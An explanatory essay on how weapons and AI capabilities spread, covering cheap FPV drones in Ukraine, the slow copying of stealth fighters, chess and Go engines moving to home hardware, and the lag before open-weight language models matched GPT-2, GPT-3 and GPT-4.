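Combatants in Ukraine were dropping explosives from drones by 2015. After Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022, Ukrainian forces used thousands of Mavics, camera drones that the Chinese company DJI makes for consumers. In 2023, as both armies ran short of artillery shells, they turned to *first-person-view* (FPV) drones, which hobbyists had used for racing. The pilot wears goggles that show live video from the drone and flies it, with an explosive attached, into the target.

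An FPV has a light frame, four electric motors, a battery, a camera, a radio and a small circuit board called a flight controller. The board reads motion sensors like those in a phone and adjusts the speed of each motor many times a second to keep the drone steady. Phone makers had already paid to make such parts small and cheap. Naked Capitalism's *Coffee Break* (2026) gives video cameras and satellite-navigation modules as examples. The American government deliberately made GPS less accurate for civilians until 2000. After that, a cheap receiver could find its position to within several metres. A Mavic can use GPS to follow a preset route when jamming cuts its radio link, while an FPV can fly without GPS because its pilot steers by sight.

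Racing hobbyists supplied most of the remaining technology. Tollast (2025) reports in *Drones*, a study of the supply chain, that both armies used the same hobby radio controller, made in Shenzhen. Ukrainians also modified ExpressLRS, a free program for long-range radio links, to avoid jamming by using more frequencies. One of Russia's first military FPVs was apparently a Chinese racing drone with added waterproofing.

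| Drone | In use from | Approximate price each |
|---|---|---|
| Predator with missiles | 2001 | $5 million (2009 dollars) |
| Bayraktar TB2 | 2014 | $5 million, or $9–11 million for Poland |
| R18, which drops anti-tank grenades | 2017 | $20,000 |
| DJI Mavic 3T, with a heat-sensing camera | 2022 | $5,000 |
| FPV drone | 2023 | under $500 for some models |

The Predator's price includes a share of its ground station, while FPV prices often leave out labour, goggles and explosives. FPVs have not become much cheaper since. *The Hidden Costs of FPV Production* (vctr.media, April 2026) put larger models at 10,000 to 35,000 hryvnias, roughly $240 to $840.

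Ukraine's drone production has grown rapidly. The country assembled about 600,000 FPV drones in 2023. *Game of drones* (Nieczypor and Matuszak) reports that it made about 2.2 million drones of all types in 2024, many of them in home workshops. In July 2026, President Zelensky put annual output at 10 million (Struck-Feshchenko, *Zelensky Says Ukraine Produces 10 Million Drones a Year*, 2026). Ukraine has reasons to advertise its strength, so that figure is less certain than the upward trend.

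The Russian and Ukrainian armies copy each other within months. In the summer of 2024, Russia introduced FPV drones controlled through a long optical fibre, which no one can jam, and it used them in large numbers from early 2025. Ukraine had tried the idea in 2023 and dropped it, but was delivering its own to units by April 2025.

Chiu (2026), in *Ukraine Kills Russia’s $19M Mi-28 Helicopter With $400 FPV Drone*, puts the helicopter's price at nearly 50,000 times the drone's. Comparisons like this leave out failed strikes. Nieczypor and Matuszak cite estimates that 60 to 80 percent of FPV strikes fail to destroy their targets, mostly because of jamming and armour. Tollast says it typically takes more than ten drones to knock out a tank, and one heavily armoured tank took 60. But even 60 drones at $500 each cost $30,000, while a Spike missile that can hit a tank out of the operator's sight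 costs $250,000.

The price of an armed drone fell by a factor of 10,000 in the 22 years between the Predator and the FPV, halving about every 20 months. The price of computing power fell at the same rate between the Cray-1 and the Pentium II, but the Pentium II could do at least as many calculations as the Cray-1, whereas an FPV can do less than a Predator. An FPV usually flies 5 to 20 km and does not come back, while the Predator had a range of over 1,200 km and could watch a place for a day before firing. Soldiers found a way to spend $500 on one of the Predator's jobs, destroying a vehicle with a precise strike, but nobody has made a drone with all of the Predator's abilities at that price.

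Parts with so many civilian uses are hard to keep from an army. Chinese drones reached Ukraine despite China's stated ban on exporting them to the war, many through third countries such as Poland. More than half of the AI-related components that investigators recovered from Russian drones came from firms based in the United States, according to CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*.

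The strong permanent magnets that drone motors need could still become a choke point. CSIS's *The Drone Supply Chain War* says that China makes about 90 percent of them, and Tollast reports that China was already limiting or closely checking Ukraine's access to them in 2025. Manufacturers can buy some drone parts elsewhere, but certain non-Chinese parts cost up to ten times as much.

### Why stealth aircraft are hard to copy

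Radar detects an aircraft by the radio waves that bounce back from it. A stealth aircraft has surfaces angled to reflect most of the waves away from the radar, and coatings that absorb some of the rest. The hard part of building one is making thousands of components to very fine tolerances and getting them to work together. Computing power was not the main obstacle, since Lockheed's scientists thought even a very slow computer would have been enough for the F-117A.

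Many scholars of international relations expected countries to catch up quickly in military technology, because a follower can copy what the leader paid to develop. In *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (2019), Andrea and Mauro Gilli argue that catching up has become harder as weapons have grown more complex. Before the First World War, Germany built battleships to rival Britain's *Dreadnought* within about three years. A modern fighter has many more parts that affect one another, so changing one can cause problems in several others. A country with stolen plans still has to find and solve many of these problems itself.

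Much of what engineers know about solving these problems is *tacit knowledge*, skill that people gain through practice and cannot fully write down. In War on the Rocks, the Gillis quote the former defence secretary Ashton Carter and his co-authors: "what cannot be written down can hardly be stolen". The Livermore weapons designer James Frank had said much the same about blueprints for a bomb.

Jet engines are the Gillis' clearest example. In *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (The Diplomat, 2019), they say that even a 0.1 percent chance of engine failure is unacceptable in a single-engine fighter. At that rate per flight, an air force flying 100 sorties a day would average one engine failure every ten days. They judged that China still lagged in engines, stealth and aerospace software.

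China's J-20 stealth fighter first flew in 2011 and entered service in 2017, about eleven years after the American F-22 did. China unveiled a smaller stealth fighter, the J-35A, in November 2024. A month later, observers filmed two new tailless Chinese aircraft in flight. By September 2025, China's navy was launching a version of the J-35 from an aircraft carrier.

In 2014 a witness told a U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission hearing, *Factors influencing the advancement of China's military technology*, that China's weapons had improved mainly because of better manufacturing and foreign technology, some of it stolen. The Gillis can reply that the foreign technology helped only because Chinese factories had become good enough to use it.

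The Gillis were right that copying a stealth fighter takes a long time, but the title of their article is less accurate now. Eleven years is much longer than Germany took to match the *Dreadnought*. The comparison may exaggerate the effect of complexity, though, because Germany was already a leading industrial power when it started, while China had to build up much of its aircraft industry along the way. We also don't know how good the Chinese aircraft are, because outsiders can count them but cannot easily measure how well they hide from radar or how long their engines last.

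### Money, organisation and tolerance for failure

In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), Horowitz proposes a more general explanation, adoption-capacity theory. He argues that the spread of a military innovation depends on how much it costs and how much an armed force has to reorganise to use it. Civilian demand can lower the cost of the equipment. Forces can reorganise more easily if they experiment, define their purpose broadly and have had less time to settle into fixed habits. Few countries adopt an innovation that is both expensive and disruptive, such as the aircraft carrier. If an innovation is cheap but disruptive, a poorer, more flexible force may adopt it before a rich one.

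The spread of FPVs fits this theory well. Ukraine created its first drone assault companies in early 2023 and a separate branch of the armed forces for drones in June 2024. Nieczypor and Matuszak say that the army's commander-in-chief underestimated drones and at first blocked the plan. In June 2025, Ukraine opened a website where brigades could order FPVs directly from manufacturers.

Richer armies have moved more slowly. The British Army received 3,000 FPVs in August 2025, and the American military ordered 10,000 that year. Tollast estimates that either supply would last only several days at Ukraine's rate of loss. The US Army's 2026 budget lists a set of six small drones, with a controller and goggles, at $34,846, or about $5,800 per drone. Britain and the United States had the money to move faster, but they were not fighting for survival and so had less reason to hurry.

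The armies also differ in how much failure they will accept. In 2022 an American quadcopter built to military standards cost $14,800, while a Mavic with a thermal camera of the same resolution cost about $5,000. The American drone was tougher and its radio link was better encrypted. A unit that expects to lose most of its drones may prefer three Mavics. A stealth fighter carries a pilot and costs tens of millions of dollars, so an air force cannot make up for unreliable engines by buying more aircraft.

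FPV builders could also learn quickly. A failed drone cost them a few hundred dollars, and they could try another design the same week. Stealth fighter engineers get far fewer chances to learn from failure, and each failure costs much more. More than a dozen American allies have avoided this problem by ordering the F-35 from the United States, much as Baykar's customers bought the TB2. China could not do that, so it had to learn to build stealth fighters itself.

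Air forces want stealth aircraft largely to get past air defences and destroy valuable targets deep inside enemy territory. On 1 June 2025, Ukraine did this without stealth aircraft in Operation Spiderweb. Its agents smuggled FPV drones into Russia, launched them near air bases, controlled them through the mobile phone network and hit several Russian strategic bombers. The operation took about eighteen months to prepare. Russia could guard against a repeat by searching trucks and protecting parked aircraft, but these measures would not stop a stealth bomber.

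## 1997–2020: Chess and Go programs from laboratory machines to phones and home computers

Chess and Go programs are much easier for outsiders to compare than Chinese stealth fighters, because anyone can make two programs play each other a thousand times. No government tried to stop them from spreading, so they also show how long the lag lasts when cost and know-how are the only obstacles. In chess, a program on ordinary processors beat the world champion in 2006, nine years after a supercomputer first did. In Go, about 26 months after AlphaGo, built by Google's DeepMind laboratory, beat one of the world's best players, the public could download a program that beat top professionals.

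Both games use the Elo rating, which predicts how many points a player will score against an opponent:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−*d* ÷ 400))

where *d* is the player's rating minus the opponent's, a win counts as 1 and a draw as half. A player who is 100 points ahead should score 64 percent, and one who is 400 points ahead should score 91 percent. Garry Kasparov, the world chess champion in 1997, had a rating of about 2,850. The scale has no maximum, so two programs can't converge on it just because the better one has run out of room to improve.

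### From Deep Blue to a phone

A chess program looks ahead by trying its own moves, the opponent's replies, its answers to those replies and so on. It scores the positions it reaches and picks the move that leads to the best score it can force. Once it finds one reply that refutes a move, it can skip the other replies to that move, which lets it look about twice as far ahead.

IBM's Deep Blue also relied on speed, examining about 200 million positions per second. Hsu (1999), in *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips*, explains that it combined 30 processors with 480 chess-only chips he had designed. It beat Kasparov 3½–2½ in a match that ended on 11 May 1997. Hsu thought a faster version of the chip might let a desktop computer, or even a laptop, beat the world champion.

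By 2006, a computer no longer needed a special chip to beat the world chess champion. That year the commercial program Deep Fritz beat Vladimir Kramnik 4–2 in Bonn, according to FIDE's *World Chess Champion Vladimir Kramnik vs. Deep Fritz* (2006). A photograph of the screen in Friedel's *Thirty years! Happy Birthday Fritz (6.1)* (2022) shows Deep Fritz searching 9.462 million positions per second, about a twentieth of Deep Blue's speed. Kramnik lost one game by overlooking a checkmate in one move in a drawn position. If he had drawn that game and the other results had stayed the same, he would still have lost 3½–2½, the score by which Kasparov lost to Deep Blue.

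Deep Fritz ran on a server, but home computers were not much slower. Coding Horror's *Chess* reports 4.45 million positions per second on a home PC with an Intel Core 2 Duo chip. According to *Rybka's Immortal Game*, the ordinary version of Fritz 10 ranked fifth among chess programs and was about 100 points weaker than its rival Rybka. By a common rule of thumb, halving a program's speed lowers its rating by about 70 points, so Rybka on a good home PC was probably about as strong as Deep Fritz on its server.

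Phones followed three years later, in August 2009, when Pocket Fritz 4 scored 9½ out of 10 in a tournament in Buenos Aires on a handheld Pocket PC, reportedly an HTC mobile phone. Its speed is usually given as under 20,000 positions per second, a ten-thousandth of Deep Blue's. ChessBase's *Breakthrough performance by Pocket Fritz 4 in Buenos Aires* (2009) gives it a rating of 2,938 for the event, though ChessBase sells the program and other accounts give 2,898. A rating based on a nearly perfect score is also unreliable, since one more draw would have lowered it by about 130 points. The phone was clearly playing at grandmaster level, but its opponents were on average more than 400 points weaker than Kasparov, so the result does not show that it could compete with a player of his strength.

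### Faster computers or better programs?

Hsu estimated that an ordinary processor would need up to 40,000 instructions to do what his chip did for one position. At 200 million positions per second, that comes to 8 trillion instructions per second. The 1998 Pentium II computer in the supercomputer comparison was rated at 408 million operations per second, roughly 20,000 times less. Closing that gap takes about 14 doublings, so at 20 to 24 months per doubling, a home computer could not have imitated Deep Blue until the 2020s. This estimate is rough because the two speeds measure different things and 40,000 is an upper limit, but it suggests that better programs shortened the wait by fifteen years or more.

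Researchers can test this more directly by running a modern program on less computing power. In *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, Hippke (2021) had Stockfish 8, a free program from 2016, play a copy of itself that had half as much time and so could search only half as many positions. He repeated the test at shorter and shorter times, through twelve halvings in all, with at least 100 games at each step. The table groups his results in fours.

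| Positions searched per move | Rating | Average loss per halving since the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 17.5 million | 3,302 | |
| 1.1 million | 3,205 | 24 points |
| 68,000 | 2,802 | 101 points |
| 4,300 | 1,903 | 225 points |

Extra speed helps a slow computer far more than a fast one. A similar test of an older program, Houdini 3, gave a smoother version of the same curve, with the loss per halving rising from 79 points to about 300. Around 1980, Ken Thompson of Bell Laboratories had also found diminishing returns when he made his chess machine, Belle, play itself at different search depths.

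Hippke estimated that Stockfish 8 needs to search roughly 80,000 positions per move to play at Kasparov's level. He concluded that a home computer of 1997 could have done this, although actual PC programs did not reach that level until about 2006. He had earlier estimated, in *Measuring hardware overhang* (2020), that a 486 processor could have done it in 1994.

Hippke's table would allow an even earlier date than 1997. It lists a 1995 Pentium at 6,200 positions per second. With three minutes per move, as in the Deep Blue match, that computer would search 1.1 million positions per move, enough for a rating of about 3,200. But old computers had little memory, and Hippke warns that his speeds for years before 2000 could be off by a factor of a few. Ratings from games between programs also may not apply exactly to games against humans. Even so, a home computer in 1997 could probably have run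 a program as strong as Deep Blue, if anyone had known how to write one.

In *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (2021), Hippke tried the reverse. Stockfish 3, from 2013, needed 32 times as much computing to equal Stockfish 13, from 2021. The computing required for a given strength therefore halved every 19 months. Good home processors meanwhile became eight times faster, doubling in speed every 32 months. Hippke attributes 30 to 50 percent of the gain in rating to hardware and the rest to better methods, though he tested only very fast games and the split might differ at tournament speed. He also tried to go back further with Rebel 6, a strong program of the 1990s, but it lost all 1,000 of its games against Stockfish on a modern computer. The losses show how little faster hardware could do for an old program, but he could not calculate the difference in rating because Rebel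 6 never won or drew.

However, faster hardware also helped people find better methods, including ones that slower machines could have run. Stockfish's developers test their changes by having the program play thousands of fast games, which would have taken far longer on the computers of 1997.

### When people already own the hardware

Hippke uses the term *hardware overhang* for a situation in which computers are already fast enough for a task but the methods are not yet good enough. During an overhang, a capability can spread very suddenly, because everyone with a suitable computer can run a better program on the day someone publishes it. A capability that requires faster chips spreads gradually, as prices fall and people replace their computers.

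In chess the overhang lasted about nine years, from 1997 to 2006. The best PC programs gained strength fairly steadily rather than in a sudden jump, as programmers found improvements one at a time. Go programs improved much more abruptly.

### AlphaGo and its imitators

A Go player has about 250 possible moves at each turn, far too many for a program to search as Deep Blue did. Programmers had also failed to write good rules for scoring a position, because a stone's value can depend on stones across the board. Before AlphaGo, the best programs were weaker than professionals.

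AlphaGo learned to judge positions instead. DeepMind trained AlphaGo's neural networks on 30 million positions from experts' games, then improved the program by having it play itself, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026). In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, by four games to one. DeepMind later said that this version ran on 48 TPUs, AI chips that Google designs for its own data centres.

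AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind described in October 2017, started with only the rules of Go. Its network suggested moves and estimated the chance of winning. A search then looked ahead along the most promising moves and usually found a better one than the network's first suggestion. Training adjusted the network to predict the search's choice and the game's winner, which improved the next search. After three days of training, the program was stronger than any human, and it needed just four TPUs to play.

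| Program | First described or released | Training | What its makers released |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | 2016 | Experts' games, then self-play | Paper |
| AlphaGo Zero | October 2017 | 3 days, or 40 days for the strongest version | Paper |
| Leela Zero | Late 2017 | Volunteers' computers, for more than a year | Code and weights |
| AlphaZero | December 2017 | 5,000 TPUs for several days | Paper |
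| ELF OpenGo | May 2018 | Final version: 2,000 GPUs for 16 days | Code and weights |
| KataGo | 2019 | About 27 GPUs for 19 days | Code and weights |

AlphaZero extended the method to chess. It won 28 of 100 games against Stockfish and drew the other 72, according to *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017).

Facebook was the first to release a program that had beaten top professionals. Tian and Zitnick (2018), in *Facebook Open Sources ELF OpenGo*, report 14 wins and no losses against four of the world's top 30 players. The program used a single GPU and took 50 seconds per move, while the humans had no time limit. *ELF OpenGo* (Tian, Ma and colleagues, 2019) gives an updated record of 20–0.

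If beating top professionals counts as a match, the lag from AlphaGo to open weights was about 26 months. The lag from the AlphaGo Zero paper was only six and a half months, because Facebook began its project in early 2018, once DeepMind had shown how to do it. But Facebook had changed the code while training its first version, so nobody could reproduce the result. Tian and colleagues call the final version, from February 2019, "arguably comparable" to the three-day AlphaGo Zero. By this stricter standard, the lag from the AlphaGo Zero paper was 16 months. Outsiders can't test whether anyone has matched the 40-day version, because DeepMind never released it.

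The lag to home hardware was barely longer. Tian and colleagues used a data-centre GPU but expected similar performance from the RTX 2060, a gaming card that went on sale in early 2019. Many players already had a graphics card that could run the program, though more slowly.

### What the papers and the volunteers contributed

By the day after DeepMind's paper on AlphaGo Zero appeared in *Nature*, the Belgian programmer Gian-Carlo Pascutto had built an untrained version of the full network on his own computer. In *Zero performance* (2017), he calculated that his gaming card would take 9.3 seconds to choose each move in a training game, compared with 0.4 seconds for DeepMind. At about 200 moves per game, he would need 1,700 years to generate the 29 million games DeepMind had used. Playing with a trained network, however, was already practical on a home computer.

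So Pascutto proposed sharing the work. He expected ten volunteers, or 80 if he was very lucky, which meant it would still take 20 to 170 years. Another programmer suggested a smaller network, which would cut the work by a factor of about eight, and Pascutto thought searching a quarter as many positions per move would also be enough. Together these changes would make the task about 32 times smaller, so 80 volunteers could finish it in about eight months, though the resulting program would be weaker. They could later use the same games to train a larger network.

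Volunteers trained Leela Zero, which after its first six months was the strongest Go program the public could download, but it lost to Facebook's ELF OpenGo by 198 games to 2. The volunteers could not train as fast as Facebook did with 2,000 GPUs, but they kept going after Facebook stopped, and Leela Zero's later networks were much stronger than ELF OpenGo. Leela Zero improved partly by training on games generated by ELF OpenGo's early networks.

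DeepMind's papers had described the method and shown that it worked without any human games, but they left out the trained weights, the code and several settings. Tian and colleagues had to choose some of the search settings themselves and could not tell how many machines had played AlphaGo Zero's training games. Working around these omissions took time and computing, but they didn't stop anyone who had enough of both.

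Better methods then removed most of the need for a large cluster. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu 2019) reports that KataGo overtook Facebook's ELF OpenGo after about 1.4 GPU-years of training, compared with 74 for ELF. This fiftyfold reduction in computing saved about as much as eleven years of falling hardware prices would, and it came little more than a year after Facebook's first release. One change was to use a long search for only a quarter of training moves and a quick search for the rest, so KataGo finished more games and had more results to learn from. Another was to train it to predict which player would end up owning each point on the board. Errors in these predictions showed which areas it had misjudged, which a win or loss alone could not.

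Volunteers have continued training KataGo since its main official run ended in June 2020, and the project was still adding stronger networks to its training site in April 2026.

Leela Chess Zero (2018) explains that the chess volunteers had to recreate AlphaZero because DeepMind had not published the program. Stockfish's developers later used positions evaluated by Leela, the volunteers' program, to train a small network that runs on ordinary processors without a graphics card, a form of distillation. They announced it with Stockfish 14 in 2021, about three and a half years after DeepMind had used 5,000 TPUs for AlphaZero.

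### Are games too narrow to tell us about AI models?

A Go program can produce unlimited training games, and the rules determine who won each one. Most tasks people want a general AI model to do have no such exact score, so developers need text or human judgements to train it. Computer programs and mathematical proofs are partial exceptions, because a machine can check many of them. Go programs are also small. Pascutto's copy of the AlphaGo Zero network used about two gigabytes of memory, so people could run a strong Go program at home almost as soon as they could download it. The largest open-weight AI models need far more memory than most home computers have.

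A program that plays ordinary games well can also have serious weaknesses that those games don't reveal. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes programs trained to beat KataGo. They won almost every game by setting up positions in which KataGo made a mistake that a decent amateur would avoid, and human players learned to use the same method. A program that imitates another can therefore match its rating without being as reliable, and the same is true of an AI model that matches another's average test score.

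For these reasons, the lags in chess and Go are poor predictors of the lags for AI models. Even the rate of improvement differs, since in most estimates for language models, the computing needed for a given result halves in less than 19 months.

Better methods have also brought gains outside games. Johannes Fichte and colleagues compared old and new SAT solvers, programs for logic problems that engineers use for tasks such as checking chip designs. New solvers running on computers from about 2000 beat solvers from about 2000 running on new computers. Some of KataGo's improvements could also apply beyond Go. Wu removed the program's techniques one at a time in short training runs and measured how much longer it took to learn. Multiplying his figures gives a speedup of about 3.6 times from techniques that could work on other problems and 2.6 times from those specific to Go. Together they give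 a gain of about nine times, well short of the full fiftyfold saving. Wu suspects that the techniques help more in longer runs and that engineering differences explain some of the rest, so it is uncertain how much of the full saving came from general techniques.

Go programs, like AI models, take far more computing power to train than to run, but the amount needed for training may fall quickly. KataGo, trained on only 27 GPUs, beat a program trained on 2,000.

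Openness like DeepMind's is harder to count on. DeepMind published its methods within months, and Facebook then gave away a finished program that had taken thousands of GPUs to train. If a laboratory keeps its methods secret and no rich competitor publishes an equivalent, volunteers may need much longer to catch up than they did in Go.

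## 2019–2024: Language models from staged release to free download

DeepMind published the method behind AlphaGo Zero but did not release the trained program. In February 2019 OpenAI did much the same with a language model called GPT-2, because it was worried about misuse. Outsiders released an equivalent six months later. GPT-3 cost about a hundred times as much to train, and the public waited two to three years for a comparable model to download. The wait for a match to GPT-4 fell to about sixteen months, even though GPT-4 cost far more to train than GPT-3, because Meta had begun giving away trained models.

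### GPT-2 and the staged release

GPT-2 learned to predict the next word from the text of 8 million web pages. Given an opening sentence, it could continue for a page or more. On familiar subjects, about half its attempts were reasonable, though it sometimes made errors such as describing fires burning under water. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) lists the misuses the company feared, including misleading news, impersonation, and automated abuse and spam. OpenAI released a small version and withheld the full 1.5-billion-weight model, the training data, and the training code. The company knew that some researchers could reproduce its work, but it hoped to limit how many did so at first and to give people time to discuss the implications.

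OpenAI then released larger versions in stages. According to MIT Technology Review, the first was 8 percent of the size of the full model and the second about a quarter. A version half the full size followed in August. OpenAI released the full model on 5 November, according to Synced's *OpenAI Releases 1.5 Billion Parameter GPT-2 Model* (2019). In its report on the process, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI explains that the pauses left time to study risks and benefits as the models grew.

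Other groups caught up during those nine months. By August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and the chip company Nvidia had trained a similar model more than five times as large. Several of these groups also chose to hold back their biggest models. Later in August, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues at Brown University published the weights of their own 1.5-billion-weight copy. *OpenGPT-2* points out that OpenAI's strategy relied on such models being difficult to replicate. Two master's students with no experience of language modelling had done much of the work on the copy, adapting code that another research group had published. The copy needed about 3 gigabytes of memory at two bytes per weight, so it could run on a gaming card immediately. For GPT-2, the lag to open weights and the lag to home hardware were both about six months.

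OpenAI's partners used the time to study the model. Researchers at Cornell found that readers gave text from the full version a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the half-size version, which made OpenAI more willing to release the rest. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda. OpenAI also built a detector that caught about 95 percent of GPT-2's text, but considered it too inaccurate to use alone. If one article in a hundred were machine-written, a detector that was right 95 percent of the time about both kinds would flag 95 machine-written articles and 495 human-written ones out of 10,000, so about five in six flags would be wrong.

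OpenAI reported no strong evidence of misuse by November 2019. This doesn't show that the delay prevented any, since GPT-2 may have been too unreliable to be worth misusing. Looking back in 2024, Jack Clark, who worked on the original release, warned against using imagined future risks to justify present policy, because their timing and severity are so hard to predict (quoted in Willison, 2024). He still supported OpenAI's 2019 recommendation that governments monitor the spread of AI more systematically.

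### What a GPT-2 costs now

GPT-2 is unusual among AI models because people have kept retraining it for years and publishing the cost. Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, has done this several times. He puts the original cost at about $43,000, for 32 of Google's AI chips running for a week at $8 an hour each (quoted in Willison, 2026). His own runs used eight Nvidia H100 data-centre GPUs, rented by the hour.

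| Date | Training time | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| 2019, OpenAI | 168 hours | $43,000 |
| July 2024 | 24 hours | $672 |
| October 2025 | 12 hours | $288 |
| January 2026 | 3.04 hours | $73 |
| 4 March 2026 | 2.02 hours | $48 |
| 14 March 2026 | 1.65 hours | $40 |

The 2024 figure comes from Best of AI's *Let's reproduce GPT-2 (1.6B)* (2024), the October 2025 figure from Willison's *nanochat* (2025), and the early March figure from the project's own page, Karpathy's *nanochat* (2025). The fastest time comes from RepoPilot, a site that summarises software projects, and at $24 an hour that run would cost about $40. The comparison from 2024 onwards is slightly inexact because Karpathy used a less thorough test of quality in 2024 than he did later.

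The cost fell by a factor of about 1,080 in 85 months, halving every 8.4 months on average. It halved about every 11 months up to July 2024 and every five months after that. The decline sped up because many more people were trying to train this particular model quickly, not because hardware suddenly got cheaper.

In the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest running since May 2024, entrants compete to train a small GPT-2 to a fixed standard as quickly as possible on eight H100s. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, counted 77 records by 36 contributors up to March 2026. Training time halved every 4.4 months, falling from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold gain on the same hardware. Most of this gain came from applying published work. METR found that techniques taken directly from existing papers and software made training 6.7 times faster, adaptations of existing work made it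 another 3 times faster, and new inventions another 1.6 times.

In October 2026, Brunborg cut the record from 39.9 seconds to 6.7 by giving the model hints based on short sequences of words (*N-gram hinted language modeling*). The contest only tests how well a model predicts text, so a trick like this may help less in a model that people want to use.

These are rental prices. As with the $200 service for cracking DES keys, an individual can pay for a few hours on a machine they could not afford to buy. Karpathy's code also runs on a single H100, but takes eight times as long.

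### Replicating GPT-3

OpenAI announced GPT-3 in May 2020. It had 175 billion weights, and customers could use it only through OpenAI's service. Pilz and colleagues estimated that training it cost at least $4.6 million in rented computing, more than students and most universities could afford.

Ben Cottier's 2022 study of how GPT-3 spread examined eight similar models. He concluded that the main obstacle for other developers was access to compute, followed by the skill to train such a large model. Wealthy laboratories overcame these obstacles quickly. DeepMind finished training Gopher, which was larger than GPT-3, in December 2020, seven months after the GPT-3 announcement. It did not announce Gopher until a year later, so counting from publication dates would put its lag at eighteen months. The South Korean company Naver announced a comparable model after twelve months, the Israeli company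 AI21 Labs after fifteen, and Microsoft and Nvidia jointly after about seventeen. None of these developers let the public download the weights.

Volunteers found compute the harder problem. In 2020 a group called EleutherAI set out to replicate GPT-3, but even with donated computing it had reached only 20 billion weights by February 2022. In May 2022 Meta produced OPT-175B, a model the same size as GPT-3, and gave the full weights to researchers who applied. Meta's engineers had nearly a thousand GPUs and still had to restart the training by hand at least 35 times in two months, mostly because of hardware failures. That July an international collaboration released BLOOM, which anyone could download. The collaboration had trained it on a French public supercomputer, with a grant of computing time worth about €3 million.

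By then the cost of matching GPT-3 was falling fast. Pilz and colleagues report that in 2022 the company Mosaic claimed to do it for a tenth of the original cost, which implies that the cost halved about every seven months. Compute was therefore a temporary obstacle for a model of fixed quality, and lack of skill became less of an obstacle as engineers published what had gone wrong. Companies' willingness to publish their models is harder to forecast. Any of the companies that matched GPT-3 in its first two years could have quickly ended the lag to open weights by releasing its own.

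### From replication to copying

On 24 February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of four models with 7 to 65 billion weights. It offered them to approved researchers for non-commercial use. About a week later someone posted a link to the weights on the message board 4chan, and anyone could download them.

The largest version of LLaMA, which had taken 2,048 GPUs about three weeks to train, could be copied in a download of about 130 gigabytes. According to Meta, the version with 13 billion weights did better than GPT-3 on most tests despite being one-thirteenth the size. Within days a Bulgarian programmer, Georgi Gerganov, had published llama.cpp, a program that could run the smaller versions on a MacBook. It compressed each weight to about half a byte, so the 13-billion-weight version took up around 7 gigabytes. A model comparable to GPT-3 could now run on a home computer, a little under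 three years after GPT-3 appeared.

Meta released its next models itself, so outsiders did not have to rely on further leaks to get newer ones. In July 2023 it published Llama 2 for both research and commercial use, and a year later it released Llama 3.1, with 405 billion weights.

OpenAI announced GPT-4 in March 2023. The date an open model first matched it depends on the test. In April 2024, Command R+, from the Canadian company Cohere, matched the original GPT-4 on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers. This is weak evidence of equal ability, because voters may prefer a pleasant answer to a correct one. Llama 3.1 is the first clear match. It scored 87.3 percent on MMLU, a broad exam, compared with 86.4 percent for the original GPT-4. On a common programming test, it scored 89 percent to GPT-4's 67.

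| Model | Announced | Training cost | First comparable download | Lag to open weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | $43,000 | Brown University's copy, August 2019 | 6 months |
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | at least $4.6 million | BLOOM, July 2022, or the leaked LLaMA, March 2023 | 25 or 33 months |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | reportedly up to $100 million | Llama 3.1, July 2024 | 16 months |

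Which model counts as the free equivalent of GPT-3 depends on how strict the comparison is, because BLOOM was as large but did worse on many English tests. Either way, the lag grew with the cost of training while outsiders had to pay it themselves, and shrank once a rich company paid it for them. Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, reports that the final training run of Llama 3.1 took 30.84 million GPU hours. At Karpathy's rental price of about $3 per hour, that would cost more than $90 million.

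Llama 3.1 did not bring GPT-4's abilities to home computers, though. Its 405 billion weights take up about 200 gigabytes even at half a byte each, which is more than six of the largest gaming graphics cards can hold together. OpenAI had also replaced the original GPT-4 with better versions before anyone could download a model that matched it.

### How the leader stays ahead

Pilz and colleagues offer a simple model of why a capability can spread widely without the leading developer losing its lead. Money buys compute at the current hardware price, and the current methods turn that compute into performance:

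compute = *h*(money)

performance = *a*(compute) = *a*(*h*(money))

Here *h* stands for hardware and *a* for algorithms. Both improve over time, so a given level of performance costs less each year and more people can afford it, which the researchers call the *access effect*. Between 2017 and 2021, for example, the cost of training a program to recognise images with 93 percent accuracy on a standard test fell from over $1,000 to $5.

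The same improvements also let a given sum buy better performance, which is the *performance effect*. Karpathy's $1,000 configuration scored 0.310 on the test he uses to compare models with GPT-2, which scored 0.257. In September 2026, Vergnes (2026), in *Training a 3.8B LLM to 0.384 CORE for $998*, scored 0.384 for about the same money, working in the evenings. Developers with $100 million to spend also benefit from these improvements.

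Suppose a laboratory trains a model for $100 million, about what GPT-4 reportedly cost, and the cost of training an equally capable model halves every six months. A company with a budget of $1 million has to wait for the cost to fall by a factor of 100, which takes 3.3 years. Someone with $1,000 needs it to fall by a factor of 100,000, which takes 8.3 years. But by the time the company can match the original model, the laboratory can spend $100 million on one that would have cost $10 billion at the start. Since both get a hundred times more for their money, the laboratory is still 3.3 years ahead.

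In this example the lag depends only on the halving time and the ratio between the budgets, so it grows if the laboratory's budget grows. Pilz and colleagues cite an estimate that large developers doubled their spending on training compute every two years. At that rate, the company would need 4.3 years to match a capability that the laboratory reaches four years from now. Spending rose much faster between GPT-3 and GPT-4, by a factor of about 20 in three years.

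The leader can lose its advantage when there is little left to improve. Programs have read handwritten digits with over 99 percent accuracy since the early 2000s, so a better one would add little, and cheap programs have caught up. But in contests such as chess, trading or litigation, being slightly better than an opponent can be worth a great deal.

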